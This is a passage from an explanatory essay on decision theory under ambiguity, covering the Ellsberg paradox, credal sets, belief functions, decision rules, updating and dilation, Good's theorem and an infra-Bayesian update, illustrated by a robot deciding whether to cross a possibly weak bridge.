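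Ellsberg also had a version with one urn, which Chandler's *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp* uses to argue against single probabilities. A third of the balls are red, and the rest are yellow and black in unknown proportions. Most people prefer betting on red to betting on yellow, but prefer betting on "yellow or black" to betting on "red or black". The first preference requires red to be more likely than yellow, and the second requires the opposite. The two choices differ only in that a black ball loses in the first and wins in the second, whichever bet the person takes. These preferences therefore violate Savage's sure-thing principle.

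One reply is that people who pay extra to bet on the first urn are wasting their money, because they could bet on the second urn and toss a fair coin to choose the colour. Their chance of winning would then be 1/2 whatever the urn contained, the same as with the first urn. This is a good argument against ambiguity aversion (a dislike of unknown probabilities) in this game, where players can bet on either colour. It doesn't apply to a robot deciding whether to cross a bridge over a river, because the robot can't bet on the bridge being weak.

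### How people choose

Oechssler and Roomets reviewed 39 experiments of this kind in 2015. *Decision Theory with a Hilbert Space as Possibility Space* reports that the median share of ambiguity-averse subjects was 59 per cent, so a large minority in a typical experiment were not ambiguity-averse.

Small changes to the experiment can also reverse ambiguity aversion. Somebody usually knows what is in the second urn, and it is sensible to avoid betting against people who know more. Chen removed this difference in information in *Is Ambiguity Aversion a Preference?*, and subjects then preferred the ambiguous bet. Albarrán, Alonso and colleagues (2025) left some of the prizes unknown instead of the probabilities, and again found that subjects liked ambiguity.

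The largest complication comes from *Ever since Ellsberg* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2026), which reanalyses a 2014 experiment. In that experiment, 154 people each made 50 decisions about how to divide a budget between three kinds of ticket, only one of which would pay. The ticket prices kept changing. The second kind had a known 1/3 chance of paying, and the first and third shared the other 2/3 in unknown proportions. People who disliked ambiguity could buy equal numbers of the first and third kinds, so that they would receive the same amount whichever of the two paid. In a second experiment, 168 people made the same sort of decisions knowing that each kind had a 1/3 chance of paying.

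Dembo and colleagues measured how closely each person's choices fitted a theory on a scale up to 1. A score of 0.9 means the choices fit if one assumes the person wasted up to 10 per cent of each budget. In the first experiment, which had unknown probabilities, nobody's choices fitted expected utility perfectly, and only 20 people's choices fitted the maximisation of any utility function. But the scores for expected utility were statistically indistinguishable in the two experiments. If unknown probabilities made people depart from expected utility, as the usual account of Ellsberg suggests, the scores should have been lower in the first.

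People still seem to have treated unknown probabilities differently from known ones. In the first experiment, 28.6 per cent of people scored above 0.9 for expected utility, while 68.2 per cent did so for the broadest class of theories with several distributions. A more flexible theory always fits at least as well, so Dembo and colleagues also simulated people who departed from a single distribution at random. The extra flexibility improved the fit more for real people than for simulated ones. People seem to make about as many errors with known probabilities as with unknown ones, but some of their departures when probabilities are unknown seem to be a systematic response to ambiguity.

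It is less clear which theory describes that response. In *An Ellsberg paradox for ambiguity aversion*, Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang (2022) ran an experiment very close to Ellsberg's. Their subjects chose much as his did, but none of the classical models of ambiguity aversion could account for those choices. Choosing the known urn is therefore weak evidence that a person has a set of distributions in mind.

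### Credal sets

A credal set is a closed convex set of probability distributions. "Convex" means that if the set contains two distributions, it also contains every mixture of them. "Closed" means that the set includes its boundary, so every event has a smallest and a largest probability in the set, called its lower and upper probability. The upper probability of an event is 1 minus the lower probability of its opposite. If p can be anything from 0.05 to 0.2, "weak" has a lower probability of 0.05 and an upper probability of 0.2, and "sound" has 0.8 and 0.95.

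The Bayesian and Boolean representations are the two extreme cases of a credal set. In the Bayesian case, the set contains a single distribution, so the lower and upper probabilities are equal. In the Boolean case, it contains every distribution over E, the set of states that the robot has not ruled out. If an event A contains every state in E, its lower probability is 1. If A leaves out some state in E, its lower probability is 0, because one of the distributions puts all its probability on that state. The lower probability is therefore the necessity function N, and in the same way the upper probability is the possibility function Π.

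The correspondence extends to decisions. The lower expectation of an action is its smallest expected utility over all the distributions in the set. When the set contains every distribution, this is the utility of the action's worst outcome, because expected utility can't be lower than that and equals it when all the probability is on the worst state. Choosing the action with the largest lower expectation is therefore maximin in this case, and ordinary expected utility maximisation when the set contains only one distribution.

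Credal sets also avoid the trouble with speeds and journey times. As Chandler points out, someone who knows nothing about a quantity x can have a set containing every distribution over x. That set also gives every distribution over 1/x, so neither description gets special treatment.

Lower and upper probabilities do not always capture everything in a credal set. Suppose the robot knows only that the bridge is at least as likely to be rusted as rotten. The probability of "rotten" is then at most 1/2, and the probabilities of "sound" and "rusted" can each be anything from 0 to 1. But a robot that stored only these limits would also allow a distribution that gives "rotten" 0.4 and "rusted" 0, which contradicts what it originally knew.

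### Evidence from an unreliable witness

Arthur Dempster in the 1960s and Glenn Shafer in 1976 developed a representation that is less general than credal sets but stays closer to the evidence. It starts with a mass function m, which divides a total of 1 among sets of states and gives nothing to the empty set. The mass on a set is the weight of evidence that the true state is somewhere in that set, without favouring any member. The belief and plausibility of an event A are

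Bel(A) = Σ m(B), over all sets B contained in A

Pl(A) = Σ m(B), over all sets B that have a state in common with A

The standard example is a witness who may be unreliable. A passer-by tells the robot that the bridge is sound. After hearing him, the designers give him an 80 per cent chance of being reliable, in which case the bridge is sound. If he is unreliable, his report gives no information, since he may still be right by luck. The mass function therefore puts 0.8 on the set {sound} and 0.2 on {sound, rusted, rotten}.

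| Event | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|
| The bridge is sound | 0.8 | 1 |
| The bridge is rusted | 0 | 0.2 |
| The bridge is rusted or rotten | 0 | 0.2 |

A Bayesian would need one more number, the probability q that the bridge is weak if the witness is unreliable. Then p would be 0.2q, which is between 0 and 0.2. Belief and plausibility are the lower and upper probabilities found by allowing every value of q. A Bayesian can also question the 80 per cent. If most bridges in the area are weak, a witness who calls this one sound is less likely to be reliable, so the designers can't judge his reliability without some opinion about the bridges.

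Belief functions have the same two extremes as credal sets. If each mass is on a single state, belief equals plausibility and both are ordinary probabilities. If all the mass is on one set E, they are N and Π. Dubois and Prade (2013), in *Modeling uncertain and vague knowledge in possibility and evidence theories*, use the cases in between to separate ignorance from randomness. A well-tested fair coin has a belief of 0.5 in each side, and an untested coin has 0 in both. When an event and its complement have equal belief, they measure ignorance about the event as 1 minus the sum of the two beliefs, which is 0 for the first coin and 1 for the second. They think the distinction matters for a machine that has to explain itself, because more evidence can remove ignorance but not randomness.

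Dubois and Prade were answering Peter Cheeseman, who had argued that AI needs nothing beyond probability. Cheeseman relied on a theorem by the physicist Richard Cox that any reasonable numerical measure of belief is equivalent to probability. Cox assumes that the degree of belief in a statement determines the degree of belief in its opposite. Dubois and Prade reply that this assumes the conclusion, because it implies that one number is enough for both. In the witness example, belief in "weak" is 0 and belief in "sound" is 0.8, but with no evidence both would be 0.

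### Graded possibility

In the witness example, one of the two sets contains the other. Whenever the sets with mass are nested like this, plausibility becomes the graded version of Boolean possibility that Lotfi Zadeh introduced in the 1970s. Suppose photographs of the bridge would probably have shown any rot, so the designers move most of the 0.2 to the smaller set {sound, rusted}. The masses are now 0.8 on {sound}, 0.15 on {sound, rusted} and 0.05 on {sound, rusted, rotten}. "Sound" has a possibility of 1, "rusted" of 0.2 and "rotten" of 0.05.

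The possibility of "rusted or rotten" is the larger of the two values, 0.2, whereas a probability would be their sum. The robot needs to store only one number per state, and it no longer has to treat rot as either fully possible or excluded. However, nested evidence can't conflict. An event and its opposite can't both have a belief above 0, so representing the testimony of two witnesses who contradict each other requires the more general theory.

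The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn has a related theory in which people rank how strongly they disbelieve a statement, from 0 for no disbelief to infinity. The rank of "A or B" should be the smaller of the ranks of A and B. Go and Anderson (2026), in *What I Disbelieve*, tested this in six experiments and found that people averaged the two ranks instead. People did follow Spohn's rule against disbelieving both a statement and its opposite, except in a lottery task. In an Ellsberg task, the paradoxical pattern was much weaker in the ranks than in bets. Ambiguity aversion may therefore come more from choosing than from believing, or ranks may just be too coarse to show it, since someone who disbelieves nothing about either urn will answer 0 every time.

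### Choosing with a range

If p is between 0.05 and 0.2, the expected utility of the bridge, 10 − 50p, is between 0 and 7.5, while that of the road is 4. Chandler lists five rules for such cases.

| Rule | An action is permissible if | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Γ-maximin | No other action has a larger lower expectation | Road |
| Γ-maximax | No other action has a larger highest expected utility | Bridge |
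| E-admissibility | It is best under at least one distribution in the set | Either |
| Maximality | No other action is better under every distribution | Either |
| Interval dominance | Its highest expected utility is no lower than the lowest of any other action | Either |

Interval dominance is too permissive. Suppose the robot could also choose to give up 1 point for no benefit before crossing. Crossing this way would be worth between −1 and 6.5, and interval dominance would still allow it. Maximality would rule it out, because crossing without giving up the point is better by 1 point whatever p is.

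Maximality and E-admissibility can disagree when there are three or more actions. Suppose the robot can cross wearing a float, which slows it down but limits the damage from a fall. Crossing with the float yields 6 if the bridge is sound and −14 if it is weak, so its expected utility is 6 − 20p. When p is 0.05, the float is worth 5 and beats the road. When p is 0.2, it is worth 2 and beats the unprotected crossing. Neither alternative is better than the float throughout the range, so maximality permits it. But crossing without it is better whenever p is below about 0.133, and the road is better whenever p is above 0.1. The float is never the best action, so E-admissibility excludes it. Excluding it seems right if the designers think one of the values of p is correct but don't know which.

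The two permissive rules don't settle whether the robot should take the bridge or the road, so the designers must add a way of choosing or have it ask someone. Γ-maximin gives an answer unless options tie, but here its answer depends only on the upper end of the range for p. The robot would take the road whether p were between 0 and 0.2 or between 0.19 and 0.2.

A compromise applies Hurwicz's rule to expected utilities, giving weight α to the lowest and 1 − α to the highest. The bridge's score is then 7.5(1 − α), so the robot crosses if α is below about 0.47. Dembo and colleagues tested a version of this rule on their subjects. In their experiment, the rule reduces to expected utility when α is 1/2. The best-fitting α was usually a little higher, so the average person was only mildly averse to ambiguity. The rule described 42.9 per cent of people better than theories with a single distribution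 did, while those theories described 44.8 per cent better. Dembo and colleagues also note that one cannot fully separate caution from ignorance by observing choices. In their experiment, someone with an α of 3/4 who considers every possible split of the unknown 2/3 chance behaves exactly like someone with an α of 1 who considers only splits that give each uncertain ticket at least 1/6.

### Two theories of ambiguity aversion

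Gilboa and David Schmeidler published a theorem in 1989 that supports Γ-maximin much as Savage's theorem supports expected utility maximisation. In their theory, an action leads in each state to a gamble with known probabilities, so one can mix two actions by tossing a coin in every state. They still require the ranking of actions to be complete, transitive and continuous, to respect dominance, and to place some action above another. They replace full independence with two conditions. Mixing each of two actions with the same constant outcome must never change their ranking, and a mixture of two equally good actions must be at least as good as either.

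Preferences satisfy these conditions if and only if there are a utility function u and a closed convex set C of distributions such that the person ranks actions by

V(a) = the smallest value of Σ P(s) · u(a, s) over all P in C

The preferences determine C uniquely, and they determine u except for its zero point and unit. Ellsberg's second urn shows why independence must be dropped. Suppose utility equals money and the probability of black ranges from 0.4 to 0.6. The lowest expectation of a bet on either colour is €40. A coin toss between the two bets is worth €50, because any decrease in the probability of black raises the probability of white by the same amount. Mixing a bet with a constant outcome can't produce this kind of hedge, so the first condition still holds. C need not match the evidence, however. The evidence about the urn allows every probability from 0 to 1, and a person who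 used all of them would pay nothing for either bet.

Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji proposed a less abrupt alternative in 2005, known as the smooth model. The agent has a weight μ(P) for each distribution P and ranks actions by

V(a) = Σ μ(P) · φ(EU(a, P))

where EU(a, P) is the expected utility of a under P, and φ is an increasing function. A straight-line φ gives ordinary Bayesian averaging, and a concave φ gives ambiguity aversion, just as a concave utility function gives risk aversion. Suppose the designers put a weight of 0.6 on p = 0.05 and 0.4 on p = 0.2. The bridge is worth 7.5 or 0, with an average of 4.5, so a Bayesian robot crosses. If φ is the square root, the bridge scores 0.6 × √7.5, or about 1.64, and the road scores √4 = 2, so the robot takes the road.

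This model uses the whole range, not only its end, but it needs a probability distribution over distributions. Designers who couldn't justify a single p will find that no easier to justify. The choice of φ also depends on the utility scale. If the designers add 40 to every utility and keep the square root, the bridge scores about 6.67 and the road 6.63, so the robot crosses. They can correct for this by changing φ along with the scale, but they can't assume the square root will suit another robot.

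### Betting probabilities

When the robot has to act, Philippe Smets's rule converts its belief function into a single probability distribution by dividing the mass on each set equally among its members:

BetP(s) = Σ m(B)/|B|, over all sets B that contain s

where |B| is the number of states in B. In the witness example, "sound" gets 0.8 plus a third of 0.2, or about 0.867. "Rusted" and "rotten" get about 0.067 each. The probability that the bridge is weak is therefore about 0.133, so the bridge is worth about 3.3 and the robot takes the road.

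The equal division applies the principle of indifference to the part of the evidence that does not distinguish between states, so it too depends on how the states are listed. If the designers list only "sound" and "weak", the mass of 0.2 splits in half, p is 0.1, the bridge is worth 5, and the robot crosses, although the witness has said the same thing in both cases. Smets could answer that only bets depend on the list, not beliefs, and that one has to choose a list before betting. But a robot's actions are what matter to the people it serves, and here they depend on whether the designers listed rust and rot separately. Γ-maximin gives the same answer for both lists, because the upper probability of "weak" stays at 0.2.

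### Elga's two bets

Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, argues that a perfectly rational agent always has a single probability. He grants that this can seem absurd. If a stranger takes a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and another tube of toothpaste out of a bag, it is hard to say how likely the next object is to be toothpaste, and a range such as 10 to 80 per cent looks more reasonable than any single number. He also accepts that different people may settle on different numbers. He objects to ranges because nobody has explained how an agent with one should act.

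Suppose an agent who cares only about money will receive two offers, one right after the other, concerning a statement H.

| | H is true | H is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet A | −$10 | +$15 |
| Bet B | +$15 | −$10 |

The agent knows in advance that both bets will be offered, and its opinion about H will not change between them. Taking both guarantees a gain of $5, so Elga thinks it would be irrational to refuse both. An agent with a single probability for H always has reason to take at least one, because bet A is favourable if that probability is below 0.6 and bet B is favourable if it is above 0.4. If the agent's probabilities for H instead range from 0.1 to 0.8, the expected value of bet A ranges from −$5 to $12.50, and that of bet B from −$7.50 to $10. A permissive rule such as E-admissibility, applied to each bet separately, then allows the agent to refuse both and miss the guaranteed $5.

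Elga considers several repairs. The agent could use the middle of the range, 0.45, but it would then value a $100 ticket on H at exactly $45, and anyone who accepts such precise prices has little reason to object to precise probabilities. Refusing bet A could narrow the agent's range to between 0.6 and 0.8, so that it would accept bet B, but the refusal is no evidence about H. Finally, the agent could follow a plan or a rule that forbids refusing both bets. Elga objects that an agent that has refused bet A faces the same possible gains and losses from bet B as one that was never offered bet A. If the agent cares only about money, he says, rationality can't require it to choose differently in the two cases.

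Chandler replies that Elga evaluates each bet as if the other did not exist. If H is true, an agent that takes bet A loses $10 only if it later refuses bet B. If it takes both, it gains $5. An agent that knows bet B is coming should take this into account. In *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, Bradley and Steele (2014) also argue that Elga's assumptions are too strong and that an agent with a range of probabilities can make reasonable sequences of decisions.

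In *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012), Elga accepts part of this criticism, conceding that Γ-maximin escapes his argument if the agent looks ahead. After taking bet A, the agent would also take bet B, because this turns a possible loss into a certain $5. After refusing bet A, it would refuse bet B, whose lower expectation is negative. The agent is therefore choosing between a certain $5 and nothing, so it takes both bets. The permissive rules do less well. Chandler proves that at least one well-known rule satisfies a slightly weaker version of Elga's principle, but finds that the most liberal rules still violate it.

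The objection to plans also has less force for a machine than for Elga's perfectly rational agent. Designers can have a robot compare complete plans before it starts and then keep to the one it chose. It would not choose "refuse both", which does worse than "take both" in every state. The designers don't have to show that each later step would be rational for an agent that had forgotten the plan. Γ-maximin needs no such commitment here, but Elga notes, crediting Teddy Seidenfeld, that the rule sometimes requires an agent to pay to avoid relevant information.

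## How each representation takes in evidence

Suppose the robot can tap the bridge and listen with a sensor that beeps at 80 per cent of weak bridges and 10 per cent of sound ones. A robot that stores a set of states can only delete the states that the evidence rules out. Because the sensor beeps at some sound bridges and misses some weak ones, neither a beep nor silence rules out either state, so the set stays the same after the test.

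A robot that stores a probability uses Bayes' rule. If p is 0.10 and the sensor beeps, the new probability is

P(weak | beep) = P(beep | weak) · P(weak) / P(beep) = 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.09) ≈ 0.47

With a credal set, the robot drops any distribution that gave the evidence a probability of 0, applies Bayes' rule to each of the others, and keeps all the results. Statisticians call this the generalised Bayes rule.

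| What the robot stores | Before | After a beep | After silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A set | {sound, weak} | {sound, weak} | {sound, weak} |
| One probability of "weak" | 0.10 | 0.47 | 0.02 |
| A range for "weak" | 0.05 to 0.20 | 0.30 to 0.67 | 0.01 to 0.05 |
| The full range for "weak" | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |

Before the test, the range from 0.05 to 0.20 includes the threshold of 0.12, so the rules for credal sets disagree about whether to cross. After the test, they all agree that the robot should cross if there was silence and take the road if there was a beep, even though a beep more than doubles the width of the range.

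The three methods are more alike when evidence excludes a state. If an infallible inspector rules out rot, a robot using a set removes "rotten" from it. A robot using a distribution that gave sound, rusted and rotten probabilities of 0.90, 0.06 and 0.04 sets the last to 0 and divides the other two by 0.96 so that they add up to 1. But most inspectors are sometimes wrong, and a robot with only a set must either treat a report as proof or ignore it.

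### When ignorance blocks learning

The sensor is no use to a robot whose range for p runs from 0 to 1, because its readings don't narrow that range. Bayes' rule leaves probabilities of 0 and 1 unchanged, and the updated values between them still fill the interval. *Higher Order Imprecise Probabilities and Statistical Testing* (2021) calls this belief inertia.

Inertia can survive any amount of evidence. Suppose the robot draws 100 balls from an urn of unknown size, putting each one back, and all 100 are white. If its credal set contains every prior over the urn's composition, one of those priors assigns probability 1 to only one ball in a million being white. Under that prior, the 100 white draws were a coincidence, and the next ball still has a one in a million chance of being white. Other priors make that chance one in a billion or smaller still, so the lower probability of white is still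 0. Removing the priors that assign probability 1 to a single composition doesn't help, because others give so little weight to the alternatives that 100 draws barely change the probability of white. *Valid and efficient imprecise-probabilistic inference with partial priors, I. First results* (2022) concludes that this way of starting from ignorance is practically useless.

It is hard to avoid, though. According to *Learning about a Categorical Latent Variable under Prior Near-Ignorance* (2007), Walley proved that a range of 0 to 1 for every uncertain event is the only coherent way to satisfy both his symmetry and his embedding principle. His practical answer was to be completely ignorant about the next ball but not about everything else. In his imprecise Dirichlet model, which *Limits of Learning about a Categorical Latent Variable under Prior Near-Ignorance* (2009) describes, each prior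 works like s imaginary draws made before the real ones. The set includes every way of dividing the imaginary draws among the colours. After n white balls in N real draws, the probability that the next ball is white lies between

n / (N + s) and (n + s) / (N + s)

Before any balls are drawn, the probability of white ranges from 0 to 1, however many colours the robot lists. With s = 2, drawing 100 white balls in a row raises the lower probability of white to 100/102, or about 0.98.

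The model gets this result from an assumption about sequences of draws. If the only colours are white and black and s is 2, it implies before the first draw that the first two balls have at most a 1/3 chance of differing in colour. Someone who knew nothing about the urn would have no grounds for that limit. The result also requires observations without errors. If the robot's camera sometimes mistakes black for white, the robot could record 100 white draws from an urn with no white balls, and the lower probability of white stays at 0.

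The designers also have to choose s, which sets how fast the model learns. The usual value is 2, but *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (2013) finds that the model then learns too fast when an event hasn't yet happened. Suppose earlier records put the chance of a weak bridge at 3 per cent, and the robot then meets 20 sound bridges. With s = 2, the estimate falls to 0.06/22, or about 0.3 per cent, even though 20 sound bridges in a row are more likely than not if 3 per cent of bridges are weak. Walley suggested using a range of values for s when there is prior information. With s from 2 to 100, the estimate ranges from about 0.3 to 2.5 per cent. The width of this range shows how far the new observations and the old records disagree.

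### Dilation

Evidence can also widen a range whatever the evidence turns out to be. Suppose somebody tosses a fair coin that has nothing to do with the bridge, and the robot's range for p is 0 to 1. A person who knows both facts then tells the robot whether they match, where a match means either heads and a weak bridge or tails and a sound one. A match has a probability of 1/2 whatever p is, so

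P(heads | match) = (p/2) / (1/2) = p

and in the same way P(heads | no match) = 1 − p. Before the answer, every distribution in the set gave heads a probability of 1/2. After either answer, the probability of heads can be anything from 0 to 1. Statisticians call this dilation.

This result is less strange than it looks, because once the robot knows that there was a match, "heads" and "the bridge is weak" are the same statement, and the robot knows nothing about the bridge. A Bayesian with a p of 0.10 would also move to 0.10 or 0.90, which average 1/2. The two possible values average 1/2 for every distribution in the credal set, but this isn't visible when the two ranges are viewed separately.

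Even so, Grünwald and Halpern (2014) argue in *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities* that conditioning each distribution can produce ranges that are not calibrated. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30 per cent of the days for which she forecasts a 30 per cent chance. If the robot repeated the experiment with many coins, half would land heads, but its range would be 0 to 1 every time. In cases like this, the robot would get calibrated ranges by ignoring the answer.

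*Constriction for sets of probabilities* (2023) treats dilation as a motive for studying update rules that can narrow a set instead. One alternative is Dempster's rule for belief functions, which multiplies masses and discards combinations that contradict the evidence. After a match, it puts a mass of 1/2 on "heads and weak" and 1/2 on "tails and sound". The probability of heads stays at 1/2, but the belief and plausibility that the bridge is weak are now both exactly 1/2. Since "no match" gives the same number, the robot goes from complete ignorance about the bridge to a precise probability whichever answer it hears. *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* (2017) calls this contraction and finds it no less unsettling than dilation, since the rule seems to create knowledge "out of thin air". The generalised Bayes rule never contracts a range of 0 to 1, so it can't learn from one either.

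### The value of an inspection

The robot can also seek out evidence. Suppose that for 1 point it can inspect the bridge, learn for certain whether it is sound, and then choose.

| | Sound | Weak | Worst utility | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the bridge | 10 | −40 | −40 | 44 |
| Take the long road | 4 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Inspect, then choose | 9 | 3 | 3 | 1 |

Inspecting has an expected utility of 9(1 − p) + 3p = 9 − 6p. This exceeds the bridge's 10 − 50p when p is above 1/44, and the road's 4 when p is below 5/6, so a Bayesian robot inspects when p is between about 0.02 and 0.83. Outside that range, it is already confident enough that inspecting would lower its expected utility. At a p of 0.10, an inspection is worth 4.4 points to the robot, because inspecting without a penalty would raise its expected utility from 5 to 9.4. The sensor is worth only 2.98 points because it makes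 mistakes. Crossing after silence and taking the road after a beep has an expected utility of 7.98.

A maximin robot with a bare set refuses to inspect, because the worst result of inspecting is 3 and the road guarantees 4. It would refuse even if the deduction for inspecting were only 0.01. Inspecting helps only if the bridge is sound, and maximin ranks options only by their worst case, which here is a weak bridge. A robot using minimax regret inspects, because inspecting lowers its largest regret from 6 to 1, and it would accept any deduction up to 6.

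With a credal set, the robot's choice depends on the upper end of the range for p. If p is between 0.05 and 0.20, Γ-maximin values the inspection at 7.8 and the road at 4, so the robot inspects. It takes the road without inspecting only if the upper end is above 5/6, and it crosses the bridge without inspecting only if the upper end is below 1/44. The maximin robot's refusal therefore comes from both a worst-case rule and near-total ignorance, and a little information about the bridge is enough to reverse it.

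### Good's theorem

In 1967, the statistician I. J. Good proved that an agent who maximises expected utility never does worse, by its own reckoning, by looking at free evidence before it chooses. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, points out that Ramsey had the idea earlier in an unpublished note, and that Hosiasson published a forerunner of the argument in 1931. The proof takes one line. If e stands for the possible results of looking, then

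Σ P(e) · max EU(a | e) ≥ max Σ P(e) · EU(a | e) = max EU(a)

where each maximum is over the actions a. On the left, the agent picks the best action for each result. In the middle, it has to pick one action for all of them, which can't be better. Looking is strictly better if some result with a positive probability would change the choice.

The theorem assumes that looking uses no resources and has no side effects that matter, so it doesn't apply if tapping might crack the bridge. It also assumes that the agent has a single prior, will update it by Bayes' rule and then maximise expected utility. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* calls the conclusion false as a general claim and examines its presuppositions. According to *Can free evidence be bad?*, the theorem doesn't extend to agents with imprecise beliefs under the plausible decision theories for them, although much depends on how such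 agents approach a series of decisions.

Grünwald and Halpern, in *When Ignorance is Bliss*, describe a doctor who must decide whether a patient has flu or tuberculosis and then learns the patient's address. Tuberculosis may be more common in some neighbourhoods, but the doctor has no idea which ones or by how much. Suppose that two-thirds of patients with these symptoms have flu, and that both mistakes are equally bad. A doctor who ignores the address and always diagnoses flu is wrong a third of the time, however address and disease are correlated. If the doctor instead conditions every possible distribution on the address, the probability of flu widens, or dilates, from two-thirds to the whole range from 0 to 1. The doctor then minimises the worst-case expected error by tossing a coin, which is wrong half the time. If 99 per cent of patients had flu, ignoring the address would be wrong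 only 1 per cent of the time, but the coin would still be wrong half the time.

Grünwald and Halpern proved that ignoring the evidence gives the best worst-case payoff whenever the doctor knows only the overall disease rates and the payoff depends only on the diagnosis. This may no longer hold if the doctor knows something about how disease varies between neighbourhoods.

Their other result concerns Bayesians who use a standard uniform prior for convenience. In one calculation, the evidence is irrelevant, both diagnoses are equally common, and one kind of mistake is 1.4 times as bad as the other. After four earlier cases, there is about a 35 per cent chance that accidental patterns lead the Bayesian to the diagnosis that risks the worse mistake. The Bayesian's expected loss is about 14 per cent higher than that of someone who ignores the evidence. This is consistent with Good's result, because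 Good averaged over the agent's own prior, whereas Grünwald and Halpern calculated the agent's loss under fixed true probabilities. The extra loss is also small compared with the possible benefit. If the evidence had settled the diagnosis, the Bayesian would have been right after the same four cases, and someone who ignored it would have been wrong half the time. A Bayesian can reduce the extra loss by giving some prior weight to the hypothesis that the evidence is irrelevant, which uniform priors give a probability of zero.

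### Plans that an agent abandons

The doctor's case also shows a conflict over time. Before hearing the address, a doctor who judges plans by their worst case thinks it best to diagnose flu whatever the address is. After hearing any address, the same doctor wants to toss a coin. The doctor can foresee this and would pay not to hear the address.

An agent is dynamically consistent if it still wants to carry out its plan when the time comes. For expected utility, this follows from the law of iterated expectation,

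E[U] = E[E[U | W]]

where U is the utility and W is what the agent will observe. The robot with the sensor can check it. Its plan is worth about 8.80 after silence, which has a probability of 0.83, and 4 after a beep, which has a probability of 0.17. The average is 7.98, the same value that the plan had at the start. Giang notes that software relies on this law when it solves a decision tree backwards, replacing each later choice with its value.

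Grünwald and Halpern explain the doctor's change of mind by imagining a bookie who picks the worst distribution in the set. If the bookie must pick before anyone knows the address, the original plan is best. If the bookie can wait until the address is known, the coin toss is best. On this view, the doctor has switched from one game to another rather than been inconsistent, and should decide which bookie to guard against. The two games have compatible solutions if the set is "rectangular", which roughly means that it contains every combination of its members' probabilities for the evidence and their probabilities given the evidence.

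Sometimes conditioning on the evidence and ignoring it are both wrong. In the Monty Hall problem, a contestant picks one of three doors, one of which hides a car. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door with a goat behind it and offers a switch. The contestant doesn't know how the host chooses when both of the other doors hide goats. Suppose switching has a tiny cost. A contestant who ignores which door the host opened will stay put and win one time in three. A contestant who conditions every distribution and then applies the worst-case rule will switch about half the time and win half the time. The best plan is still to switch always, which wins two times in three, but the contestant can find it only by comparing complete plans in advance.

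One might expect the conflict to be worst under complete ignorance, but maximin is consistent there. Giang assumes that vacuous belief stays vacuous after evidence excludes some states. He then asks which ways of valuing an action satisfy the law of iterated expectation, with the average replaced by the new way of valuing. With utilities on a scale from 0 to 1, and a few conditions such as continuity, he proved that there must be a constant a for which the value of an action is

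- its best outcome, if that is at most a
- a, if its outcomes lie on both sides of a
- its worst outcome, if that is at least a

Hurwicz's rule gives weight a to the best outcome and the remaining weight to the worst, so it becomes maximin when a is 0 and maximax when a is 1. For any a between these extremes, the rule can value the same bet differently in one step and in two. If a bet pays 10 when the bridge is sound and 0 when it is rusted or rotten, a robot that weights the best and worst outcomes equally values the bet at 5. If the robot will first learn whether the bridge is rotten, the bet will then be worth 0 if it is and 5 if it isn't, so the same rule values it at 2.5 today. A robot that evaluated the bet in one step would refuse to sell it for 4 points, while one that used two steps would accept.

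Setting a between 0 and 1 is a consistent but crude compromise. Suppose a corresponds to 5 points on the robot's own scale. Crossing without looking can yield 10 or −40, and inspecting first can yield 9 or 3. Each option has one outcome above 5 and one below, so the robot would value them equally.

### The infra-Bayesian update

Maximin passes Giang's test only because the belief in that test is vacuous. The doctor knows that two-thirds of patients have flu, and in such intermediate cases conditioning each distribution can still overturn a plan. Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of learning and decision that keeps the worst-case rule but changes the update. *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, by Diffractor and Vanessa, explains the change with a small example.

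An agent sees a fair coin land and then says "heads" or "tails". It is in one of two environments and has no probabilities for them. In COPY, it gets 1 for naming the side that the coin shows and 0 otherwise. In REVERSE HEADS, it gets 0.5 for either answer if the coin lands tails. If the coin lands heads there, it gets 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads". When the coin lands tails, saying "tails" is best, because it scores higher in COPY and makes no difference in REVERSE HEADS.

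Now the coin lands heads. If the agent conditions each environment separately, "heads" is worth 1 in COPY and 0 in REVERSE HEADS, while "tails" is worth 0 in COPY and 1 in REVERSE HEADS. Both have a worst case of 0, so the agent has no reason to prefer either, even though the two complete plans were not equally good before the toss. The infra-Bayesian agent therefore also keeps the value that each environment would have contributed if the coin had landed tails, which is half of 1 in COPY and half of 0.5 in REVERSE HEADS.

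| Environment | Value from the tails branch | Total for saying "heads" | Total for saying "tails" |
|---|---|---|---|
| COPY | 0.5 | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 | 0.5 + 0 = 0.5 |
| REVERSE HEADS | 0.25 | 0.25 + 0 = 0.25 | 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.75 |
| Worst case | | 0.25 | 0.5 |

The agent says "tails", as it would have planned to do before the toss.

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, give the general formula, along with some small experiments. Each member of the set is a pair (λμ, b), where μ is a probability distribution over histories, λ is a scale factor and b is the offset, the value carried over from branches that the evidence has ruled out. A member values a return function f, which gives each history a number, at λ times the expected value of f under μ, plus b. The agent judges a plan by its lowest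 value over all members. Let L be 1 for histories that fit the observation and 0 for the others, and let g be the return that the agent's plan earns. The update is

(λμ, b) → (λμL, b + λμ((1 − L)g))

The first part deletes the histories that didn't happen, without rescaling the rest. The second part adds the expected return of the deleted histories to the offset. In the example, both members start with λ = 1 and b = 0, and their offsets become 0.5 and 0.25.

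Finally, the agent rescales the whole set so that a guaranteed return of 0 has a value of 0 and a guaranteed return of 1 has a value of 1. Here it subtracts 0.25 from every total and doubles the result. The worst cases become 0 for "heads" and 0.5 for "tails", so the choice is the same.

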